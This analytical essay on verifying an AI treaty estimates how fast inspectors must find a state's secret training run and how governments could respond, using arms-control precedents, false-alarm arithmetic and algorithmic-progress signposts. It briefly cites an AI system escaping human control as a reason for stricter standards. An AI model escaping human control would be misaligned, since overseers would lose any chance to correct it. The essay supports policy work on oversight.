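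In October 1983 Reagan's national security adviser sent him an article on Soviet cheating with a cover memo titled *Soviet Violations of Arms Control Agreements: So What?* (Clark, 1983). The White House published its accusations in January 1984, qualifying some with "almost certainly" or "probably" (Kaplan, 1985, *Radar Site in Siberia Most Critical Pact Breach*). The administration described the Siberian radar as "almost certainly" a violation until February 1985, when it called the violation definite (*Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*). A Pentagon-led study of possible responses was still unfinished in the autumn of 1988 (Los Angeles Times, *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*). The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted the violation to his parliament in October 1989 (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*).

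The first unqualified accusation came 19 months after the first picture, a tolerable delay because the radar was unfinished. In the same time, a state with 100,000 hidden H100s could complete the 10^27 FLOP run from the previous examples twice.

The debate over Iran's nuclear program produced more careful estimates of how long detection and response would take, because a one-year breakout time made people ask what would have to happen within that year. In the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, divides breakout time into detection and action. He estimates that inspectors would notice a violation Iran didn't try to hide within about two weeks, and that the agency's board would need another week or two to act. If Iran hid the violation, laboratory analysis of samples would take at least two months, and a second round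 to confirm the result would take at least another.

Hayden, Heinonen and Takeyh were more pessimistic in *The Iran Time Bomb*. They expected American intelligence agencies to need months to be sure. The IAEA would then have to negotiate access with Iran, which could take months, and the United States could need months more to persuade Russia and China, either of which could veto action by the UN Security Council.

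An AI treaty would involve similar steps, plus the problem of establishing who was responsible. A government might say that a private company had run the hidden cluster without permission, or that a foreign customer had rented it. The last column below gives rough estimates based on the precedents, since nobody has carried out these steps for AI.

| Step | Precedent | Possible time for AI |
|---|---|---|
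| Confirm the first sign | Iran: two weeks if open, three months if hidden | 2 weeks to 3 months |
| Attribute the project to a government | American claims in the 1980s about Soviet chemical and biological weapons, which many allies never accepted | 1 week to 1 month |
| Inspect the site | MIRI's draft: six days, if the council agrees. Iran: possibly months | 1 week to 3 months |
| Decide on a response | IAEA board: one or two weeks. Security Council: months | 1 week to 3 months |
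| Carry it out | Air strikes: days. Sanctions: months or longer | A few days to 6 months |

If the steps follow one another, they take six weeks to 16 months in total. Governments could shorten this by doing some of the steps at the same time, for example by preparing a response while inspectors are still asking for access.

They could also choose their response before any violation occurs. Koch and colleagues recommend this, and note that when the United States signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, an illegal radar seemed very unlikely because it would be so easy to see. Planning for a treaty partner's cheating can be awkward, but a visible plan also warns the partner. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that the pace of AI will require response times that defense planners have never seen and are not prepared for.

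The number of governments involved also affects the response. Koch and colleagues point out that the radar was the only purely bilateral case of their four and the only one that ended in compliance without a war. America's allies doubted that the violation was serious, and would probably have wavered if they had been parties to the treaty. Roberts adds that states tend to lose interest in cheating that does not threaten them. A treaty between the United States and China would avoid some of these problems, but the accused government would be one of the two deciding on the response.

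### How early detection would have to come

Take the secret run that needs 290 days, or about 9.5 months. Suppose everything from the first sign to the end of the response takes three months, which is toward the fast end of the range above. Then

*9.5 − 3 = 6.5 months*

is the latest that the first sign can appear. If inspectors have a 5 percent chance of discovering the project each month, the chance that they do so in time is

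*1 − 0.95^6.5 ≈ 28 percent*

To have a 90 percent chance, they would need to discover about 30 percent of such projects each month. The table shows what happens if the response is faster or slower.

| Time from first sign to end of response | Latest useful discovery | Chance of success at 5% a month | Monthly chance needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 months | 39% | 22% |
| 1 month | 8.5 months | 35% | 24% |
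| 3 months | 6.5 months | 28% | 30% |
| 6 months | 3.5 months | 16% | 48% |
| 9 months | 2 weeks | 3% | 99% |

Faster decisions help but cannot make up for poor detection. If inspectors found only 5 percent of projects each month, even an instant response would succeed just 39 percent of the time. With better detection, a slow response becomes the main problem. If inspectors found 30 percent of projects each month, a three-month response would succeed 90 percent of the time, but a nine-month response would succeed only 16 percent of the time.

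The result also depends on how much work the state must do on the hidden chips. If it first spends a year using them for experiments, the whole project takes about 22 months. With three months set aside for a response, inspectors have 19 months to find the project, and a 5 percent monthly chance of detection gives them a 62 percent chance of finding it in time. But if the state already has a frontier model and needs only 10^26 FLOP of further training, the run takes 29 days. A three-month response would then be too slow even if inspectors found the project on the first day.

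Being caught may lead a state to finish its training run sooner. A state caught after 6.5 months has done about two thirds of the run and no longer has a secret to protect, so it could move the unfinished model to 10 million declared chips. The remaining third would then take roughly four days to three weeks, rather than about three months. It would take less than a day if the work could be divided evenly among the chips, but training steps have to happen in order. Governments would therefore need to secure the declared chips before accusing anyone, or have limits on those chips that take weeks to undo. Otherwise the warning time would depend on how quickly the cheater reacted to the accusation.

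If a state broke out openly, other governments would know at once. They would have about seven weeks to respond if the state still had experiments to do, or as little as a couple of weeks if it had already done them. Either is too short for a new round of sanctions or a debate at the Security Council. Only a response that governments had already agreed on, and could carry out within days, would have much chance of working.

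### What each response could achieve

Iklé's four consequences were meant for weapons, which a cheater has to keep building and maintaining. A cheater can copy a trained model, so a response may work well only if it comes before the training run ends.

Sanctions are the usual first response to a violation, but they are the least likely to take effect in time. A statement in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 113-677*, from the period of the Iran talks, doubted that governments could quickly rebuild sanctions they had lifted, and concluded that a one-year warning would probably leave only a military option. Hayden and colleagues made the same point about pressure on an economy that had just reopened to trade. Sanctions might still deter a government that is considering a secret project, since it would have to live with them for years. Once the model exists, sanctions make it more expensive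 but do not remove it. The United States and China would also hurt themselves by imposing them. Iklé foresaw that a country injured by a violation it could no longer prevent might decide its other interests mattered more.

Cutting off the supply of chips is a more targeted response. It would prevent a cheating state from replacing broken chips or expanding, and would limit how many copies of the model it could run after training. But it would not stop a training run already under way on hidden chips. The threat is also weaker against China, because American export controls already restrict the chips it can buy.

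The injured state could resume its own training, a restorative measure in Iklé's terms. With 10 million declared chips, it might catch up in about seven weeks, including time for experiments. This is the only response that could still work after the cheater's model exists, provided a lead of a few weeks is not decisive. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, thinks the first mover's advantage in AI-driven cyber operations is "significant but perishable," according to ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*. If he is right, a country that caught up quickly could use its own model to find and repair weaknesses before its rival had exploited many of them.

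This response would answer one forbidden training run with a second, hurried one. It would protect the balance between two states but destroy the limit that both had agreed to, which is close to the worst outcome for anyone who supports a treaty because they fear superintelligence itself. Iklé preferred a response harsh enough to leave the cheater worse off, and he wrote that the injured side must be ready to spend more on defense and risk "a step-up in military competition." In AI, that competition would mean a faster race, so his preferred response has the same problem.

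Sabotage could instead provide more time to respond. If a cyberattack delayed the secret run by two months, the deadline for discovery in the worked example would move from 6.5 months to 8.5. With a 5 percent chance of discovery each month, the chance of finding the run in time would rise from 28 to 35 percent. Sabotage after the training finished might miss some copies of the model.

Force is the fastest way to stop a breakout. The International Crisis Group argued during the Iran negotiations that air strikes could begin within days, so it mattered little whether breakout took six months, 12 or 24. That estimate leaves out the time needed to decide on a strike. In Brookings' *Preventing a Nuclear-Armed Iran* (2014), Robert Einhorn, a former American arms control official, expected governments to try diplomacy and sanctions first, which he thought could take many months. He thought other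 countries would accept an attack as legitimate only if those efforts had failed.

Some evidence suggests that threats of force work. Koch and colleagues found that military threats may have been the most effective inducement in three of their four cases. But those threats were aimed at a defeated Germany, Iraq and North Korea. Hayden and colleagues observed that the United States had never used force in response to a violation of an arms control agreement it had negotiated. A strike on a data center in China or the United States would risk nuclear war, and the cheater would know that its rival was aware of that risk.

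Before training ends, a rival can use sabotage, force or control of declared chips to deny the cheater the benefit of the model. Afterwards, the rival can only limit how widely the cheater uses the model, or match it.

### How often an alarm would be wrong

Most early evidence would be doubtful, and governments would be slow to take such risks on it. If monitors checked 1,000 cases and a state was cheating in 50 of them, monitoring that caught 90 percent of the cheating and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the compliant cases would produce 45 correct accusations and about 48 false ones.

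- Of the 50 cheaters, 45 set off an alarm.
- Of the 950 who comply, about 48 set off an alarm.

Only 45 of the 93 alarms, about half, are right. The monitoring is fairly accurate, but there are so many more innocent cases than guilty ones that it produces about as many false alarms as true ones. If only 1 percent of states cheated, about 15 percent of alarms would be right.

A second check would make alarms much more reliable. If it were as accurate as the first and failed only for unrelated reasons, an alarm raised by both checks would be right about 95 percent of the time. But only 81 percent of cheaters would set off both alarms, and the second check would use up some of the warning time, as the second round of samples would in Iran.

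How sure a government needs to be depends on what it plans to do. Let *C* be the cost of acting against an innocent state and *L* the loss from ignoring a guilty one. If acting would prevent the loss, it is worthwhile when the chance of guilt is above

*C ÷ (C + L)*

Suppose *L* is 100. If the suspicion is wrong, requesting an inspection might do 1 unit of harm, so a 1 percent chance of guilt is enough to justify it. A military strike on an innocent nuclear power might do 1,000 units of harm, so it requires a 91 percent chance. An alarm that is right half the time would therefore justify an inspection but not a strike. This supports graduated responses like those Daley recommends.

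Now suppose a government believes that its rival's model would give the rival permanent dominance, and puts *L* at 10,000. The threshold for a strike falls to 9 percent, so the government would attack on a single alarm, and about half of its attacks would hit states that had kept the treaty. Believing that AI will be decisive makes governments respond faster, but it also makes false alarms far more dangerous.

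In real cases, people disagree about the probabilities. In 1984 the Federation of American Scientists judged that few, if any, of the alleged Soviet violations could be proven, because some treaty terms were ambiguous and the evidence was inconclusive. Dewey, who wanted a much harder line on Soviet cheating, agreed that most evidence was sketchy and that analysts hesitated to call something a violation without proof they were unlikely to get. Nobody disputed that the building at Krasnoyarsk existed, but the Soviets said it was for tracking objects in space. A government accused of secret AI training could say that its chips were serving customers, and inspectors might need weeks of access to show otherwise.

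Other governments may also have reasons to remain unconvinced. Roberts notes that many of America's friends distrusted its evidence after the weapons allegations of the 1980s, but that some found it easier to dispute the evidence than to join in punishing anyone.

### Who decides how much doubt is acceptable

Better instruments can reduce doubt, but somebody still has to decide how much doubt is acceptable. The standard example is the 1963 test ban dispute. Seismometers could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven.

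Suppose there were 50 ambiguous tremors a year, five of them secret tests, and inspectors chose which to investigate at random. Three visits would have a 28 percent chance of finding at least one test, and seven visits would have a 55 percent chance. Good intelligence about where to look would improve both figures. A seismologist could calculate these odds, but could not say whether 28 percent was enough to deter a test, or whether 55 percent was worth giving foreigners four more opportunities to look around. Daley describes each government's number as a political judgment about how much uncertainty to accept. The governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, so compromising on five visits might not have produced a treaty.

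Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, as Daley reports it, shows how opponents and supporters of a nuclear test ban used the same science. A state could muffle a test by setting it off in a very large underground cavity. This could work, but only with the right geology, and only if the state dug the cavity unnoticed and contained the explosion. Opponents chose assumptions that made evasion look easy and treated any chance of it as fatal to the treaty. Supporters stressed how hard it would be and what would happen to a government caught trying. Evidence ruled out some claims on each side, but it could not settle how much risk was acceptable.

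Negotiators of an AI treaty would face the same kind of argument over how large an undeclared run inspectors must detect, how quickly, and with what probability. Joint tests could at least establish how well each detection method works before governments take fixed positions. An international group of scientists did this for the nuclear test ban, but it took two decades, which Daley considers far too long for AI.

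Past treaties suggest that the danger of a weapon has only a modest influence on how strict verification becomes. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on features such as the depth of inspectors' access and whether a state could refuse an inspection. Treaties on high-risk weapons averaged about 14 points more than those on low-risk ones. But the Biological Weapons Convention scored only 19, while START scored 59 and the Open Skies Treaty, which only allows observation flights, scored 36. Wan and colleagues attribute these exceptions to the politics of the negotiations, and say the strictest treaties came from rivals with equal reason and ability to demand checks of each other. The scores depend on weights the researchers chose, but no reasonable weights would close the gap between START and the Biological Weapons Convention.

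Nuclear policy specialists Panda and McKeon, in *Trust, but P(verify)* (September 2026), warn AI researchers against basing the standard for good verification on the worst case. They argue that politics has been a bigger obstacle to verifying nuclear agreements than technology. They concede that governments find it harder to avoid worst-case thinking as the stakes rise. Fear of a Soviet first strike never fully left American planning, and the equivalent fears in AI are of an uncontrolled superintelligence and of a rival reaching a key capability first.

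One objection is that the worst case in AI may be much worse than a few hundred extra warheads. Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy told Rodriguez in a 2025 interview that the most important question about AI and international security is whether it can undermine nuclear deterrence. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* describes one way it might. For each dollar one side spends on nuclear missiles, the other must now spend about ten on defenses. If a country with a lead in AI could automate most of the work of designing and building interceptors, it might make them for $100,000 each while its rival's missiles still cost $1 million. Defense would then cost less than offense. A treaty that failed to detect the training run behind such a lead would have failed at its most important task.

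This is a good reason for a stricter standard only if the lead would last long enough to build the interceptors. Building them would take factories and years of work as well as designs, and a rival that noticed could use that time to catch up. The argument is stronger for a very fast intelligence explosion, or for a system that escapes human control, because in those cases there may be no later chance to respond.

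Even so, a government that demands near-certain detection has to compare the treaty with what would happen without one. A 28 percent chance of stopping a secret run in time is far below 90 percent, but without a treaty the rival could train the same model openly on all its chips, and there would be no agreed right to stop it.

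## Signposts that would shorten the warning time

Each breakout time calculated so far is correct for only one date. If training methods improve, a hidden stock of chips too small to matter in 2026 may be large enough in 2028, even if the cheater never adds a chip.

James Dewar and his colleagues at RAND developed assumption-based planning for the US Army as a method for plans with this weakness. Planners list the assumptions a plan depends on and pick out those that could fail during the plan's lifetime. For each one, they choose a signpost, an observable development that would show the assumption weakening or holding. They also decide in advance how to keep the assumption true and how to prepare for its failure.

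### How better methods help a hidden project

Suppose a capability needs *R* FLOP when the treaty begins, a hidden project can do *A* FLOP in one training run, and better methods divide the requirement by *g* each year. After *t* years the requirement is *R ÷ g^t*. The project can reach the capability once that equals *A*, so

*t = ln(R ÷ A) ÷ ln(g)*

In 100 days, 10,000 hidden H100s can do about 3.5 × 10^25 useful FLOP. If the capability needs 10^27 FLOP, that requirement has to fall by a factor of 29 before these chips can reach it in 100 days. The table shows how long that takes and updates the earlier example, in which 80,000 hidden H100s could do 10^27 FLOP within a year.

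| Yearly fall in FLOP needed (*g*) | Years until 10,000 hidden H100s are enough | Hidden H100s that match 80,000 after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.9 | 20,000 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 9,000 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 800 |
| 20 | 1.1 | 200 |
| 50 | 0.9 | 30 |

A mistake about *R* changes the timeline less than one might expect. If the capability needs 10^28 FLOP, the project takes another 2.1 years at *g* = 3, or one more year at *g* = 10. A sudden sevenfold improvement, like the transformer, would bring the date forward by 1.8 years at *g* = 3, or by ten months at *g* = 10.

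The formula leaves out experiments and the 100 days of training, and assumes that the cheater learns every new method as soon as anyone else does.

### Estimates of the yearly gain

The factor of three that Scher and colleagues use comes from a 2024 study of models released between 2012 and 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives four to eight, depending on the method and model family, with error margins as wide as one to ten.

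More recent estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, gives a best guess of ten, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between two and 50. In the example, that range corresponds to anywhere from ten months to almost five years. The evidence is poor because developers often keep their training FLOP secret, and because models soon get nearly everything right on any one test, making it hard to compare them over long periods. Developers also tune models to do well on popular tests, so scores may exaggerate the gains.

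MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measured how fast the lowest training FLOP used to reach a given test score fell among models from 2023 to 2025. Across score levels, the median decline was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was 60-fold. MIRI expected a decline of about 20-fold the following year, with an 80 percent interval of two to 200.

These figures measure how efficiently developers can repeat what an earlier model has done. They suit a secret project to reproduce an existing capability, since it can train on a frontier model's answers. Epoch AI mentions an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of a larger model's performance with 3 percent of the training computation. A lower figure is more plausible if the treaty is meant to prevent a capability that no model has yet, because the project would have no model to copy.

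### Whether a small project gets the same gains

Some methods help large training runs much more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested well-known improvements separately and found that most gave small gains, adding up to less than a factor of ten. For runs as large as those of 2023, 88 percent of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from two others: the switch from an older network design to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. According to Epoch AI, the transformer needed 6.3 times less computation than the older design in runs of 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16.

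If most progress is like this, a project with a fixed number of chips will fall behind the published rates. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the estimate for 2023 extrapolates from them by a factor of 100,000. The experiments also leave out better training data, which Epoch AI thinks may explain much of the progress. It points out that models had kept improving over the previous year without much growth in training FLOP.

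The argument also depends on how small the project is. A run of 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP on 10,000 hidden chips would be larger than GPT-4's, so it could benefit from any method that works at GPT-4's scale. Scale dependence is therefore a better reason to tolerate a 16-chip cluster than to tolerate a hidden site with thousands of chips.

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) shows how to correct for the effect with an example that uses invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. The old methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so the efficiency gain appears to be a factor of 3.3. The company then tries the new methods at the old size, 10^25 FLOP, and finds that the old methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match the result, so the gain with a fixed number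 of chips is only a factor of 2.5.

Davidson asks whether AI could rapidly improve itself without more chips, and a hidden project would also lack more chips. In the example above, the correction would lengthen its wait from 2.8 years to 3.7. He thinks the real correction is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and training runs grow little in that time. He wants companies to publish the comparison, which a treaty could require.

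### Faster progress in 2026

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, published two findings in November 2026 that suggest progress has sped up. For the first, its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data on test scores, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

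Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the main measure, an index that combines many tests, was rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and adding other companies' models gave 1.4. METR guesses that help from AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the speed-up, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

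Anthropic redacted most of the strongest evidence about how much AI assistance contributed to its speed-up, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR says much of that evidence could plausibly be read in several ways. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may have had the same speed-up as OpenAI, a year later. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it began training models to reason at length and AI agents were not yet good enough to help much with research. If Anthropic's speed-up had the same cause, AI assistance explains less of it, and there is less reason to expect another doubling soon.

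METR's other finding is about pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how bad its predictions are. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the losses of 13 OpenAI models going back to GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to these losses for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

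It would be wrong to use seven as *g* in the formula. The fall in loss also reflects larger training runs, and the ratio is high partly because loss fell so slowly in the earlier years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2's loss was barely better than that of GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. He adds that the test sample was small and that OpenAI had changed how its models divide text into tokens, which can affect the score.

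The timing may also have an ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the forum user gw suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem, and then applied two years of saved-up research and spare computing power at once. A gain like that would soon run out. METR's broader measures of capability show no matching jump. METR suggested on December 5 that this may be because some models make better use of long answers than others, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

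### Whether the gains would continue under a treaty

All these measurements come from companies that were adding chips quickly. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models what happens if they stop. In this model, better algorithms come from spending on computing power, so the length of tasks AI can handle grows in proportion to the growth in computing power. A freeze like MIRI's would then end most progress, even without a ban on research.

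But the model assumes that AI cannot keep improving its own software without more chips. METR's first finding makes that assumption less reliable. A secret project could run copies of existing AI models as researchers. A project with only 10,000 chips would have to divide them among these researchers, their experiments and the final training run. Progress would probably be slower than at Anthropic, but nobody has measured how much slower.

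Under Plan A, the gains would be more likely to continue, because a secret project could copy what the declared companies published. If regulators halved the pace of the search for new methods, *g* would fall from 10 to its square root, about 3.2, and the wait in the example would roughly double, from 1.5 years to 2.9. Parties to a treaty who expected such a slowdown would have to keep measuring whether it was happening.

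### Other signs to watch

The sign to watch for training across distant sites is the compute used in finished runs. If that compute keeps growing twentyfold a year from Covenant-72B's 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, a run will pass 10^25 FLOP around May 2027. A finished run of that size would be better evidence than another short test like Orion-100B.

Chips made outside the monitored supply would let a hidden project grow. If its stock multiplies by *h* each year, the formula becomes

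*t = ln(R ÷ A) ÷ (ln(g) + ln(h))*

At *g* = 3, a project that doubled its chips every year would need 1.9 years instead of 3.1. The earliest signs that a covert factory had become possible would probably be a working rival to ASML's machines, or high-bandwidth memory from a company other than the three that make it now.

More efficient chips have a similar effect at a site that has to stay small. If the site always had the newest chips, its computing capacity could grow by a factor of about 1.6 a year without using more power, and its wait would fall from 3.1 years to 2.1. It could get those chips only through smuggling or an unmonitored factory, so efficiency is a much more serious problem if chip tracking is also failing.

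Cheaper inference could make hidden chips dangerous even if they are never used for training. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given test score had been falling five- to tenfold each year. Better algorithms accounted for about a factor of three, and only that part helps someone who already has the chips. At the full rate, GPT-6.2 Astra's $168 attack on AISI's test network would cost $17 to $34 a year later, though the paper did not measure hacking.

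More inference can also make a model more capable. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up around the time developers began using more inference and reinforcement learning. One of its four measures showed no speed-up. That measure uses a test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, limits that a secret project would not have to accept.

The warning time would be longer if automated researchers made slow progress. A July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* argues that even millions of them might, because they would have to divide up their work and combine the results. The report would gain support if companies added many more AI researchers and progress barely changed. The same page has some early evidence against this. Contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8 percent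 of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2 percent a year earlier.

The warning time would also lengthen if new methods turned out to give much smaller gains when the number of chips was fixed, or if a search at the start of the treaty found most of the missing chips.

### Readings and trigger levels

The trigger levels below are all illustrations. Negotiators would have to set their own, preferably before they knew which country a trigger would hurt.

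| Signpost | Latest reading | Part of the test affected | Trigger level (illustration) | Treaty response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly fall in FLOP needed for a fixed capability | Best guess a factor of 10; likely range 2 to 50 | Breakout time; size of a significant violation | A factor of 5, measured with chips held constant | Lower the FLOP limits and search for smaller sites |
| AI help with AI research | About 80 percent of a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic | Breakout time | Any speed-up in a year when training runs do not grow | Restrict the use of models for AI research |
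| Pretraining loss | Falling 0.156 a year at OpenAI since February 2026 | Breakout time | The same rate at two companies for another six months | Examine their training methods and review the limits |
| Training across distant sites | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP in one run | Detection time | A finished run of 10^25 FLOP | Register smaller clusters and inspect more sites |
| Chips from unmonitored factories | No covert factory for frontier chips thought possible | Breakout time; detection time | Capacity for 10,000 H100-equivalents a year | Audit the factory and its suppliers |
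| Price of a fixed level of performance | Falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year | Size of a significant violation | 10,000 chips can run enough copies to do serious harm | Limit unregistered inference chips |
| Work per watt | Rising by a factor of 1.6 a year | Detection time | 20,000 H100-equivalents in a 10-megawatt site | Check sites that use less power |
| Limits on automated research (lengthens warning) | A theoretical argument, not yet measured | Breakout time | Twice as many AI researchers add less than 10 percent to progress | Postpone the next cut in the limits |

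### Whether the limits could keep up

Under MIRI's draft, governments could change the FLOP limits after the treaty took effect, and Scher and colleagues want few countries on the council so that it can act quickly. Even a fast council could fall behind, because models trained within the limit would keep improving while it was being revised. Over a six-month revision, they would improve as much as if the limit had risen by a factor of 1.7 at *g* = 3, or 3.2 at *g* = 10. Over two years, the factors are nine and 100. The draft's thirty-day emergency power avoids the delay, but the United States and China can each veto it, and either would have a reason to if it was doing well under the old limit.

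The Montreal Protocol has a better procedure, which lets a two-thirds vote of its parties tighten the schedule for a chemical it already covers. The change binds all parties about six months after official notice, without new ratification. Voting works less well in a treaty that depends on two countries. They could instead agree at the start that the limits will fall every year unless both vote to stop the cut, so neither could stop it alone. But scheduled cuts soon become impractical. At *g* = 10, MIRI's limit of 16 unregistered chips would have to fall to one or two after a year, which would require many harmless users to register.

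A council also needs recent information. The break in OpenAI's pretraining loss came in February 2026, but the company didn't publish it until late November. At *g* = 10, the FLOP needed for a capability would have fallen more than fivefold in those nine months. Outsiders who see only released models may miss a change altogether. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the speed-up at Anthropic is clear only when its unreleased models are included.

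Even good access may not settle whether a company has reached a trigger. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter most for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

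One way to avoid constant revision is to limit a result of training instead of its FLOP. Pachocki proposes that companies adopt common limits, based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. These limits would not have to change when training methods became more efficient, because companies would reach them sooner. In reply, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes shared measures but thinks loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

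The main problem with a limit on pretraining loss is that later training can make a model much more capable without changing that loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A limit on loss could push companies toward reinforcement learning, and they could look for better training methods while they wait.

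Lowering any legal limit would not slow a project that already ignores the law. In the example of 80,000 hidden H100s, the number of chips needed falls to 10,000 in 1.9 years at *g* = 3, or in about 11 months at *g* = 10. A site with 10,000 chips is near the size at which data centers begin to blend in with other buildings. By then, inspectors would need better ways to find small sites, and governments would need to be ready to respond faster. Both take longer to arrange than a new treaty limit, so work on them would have to begin while the readings still looked safe.
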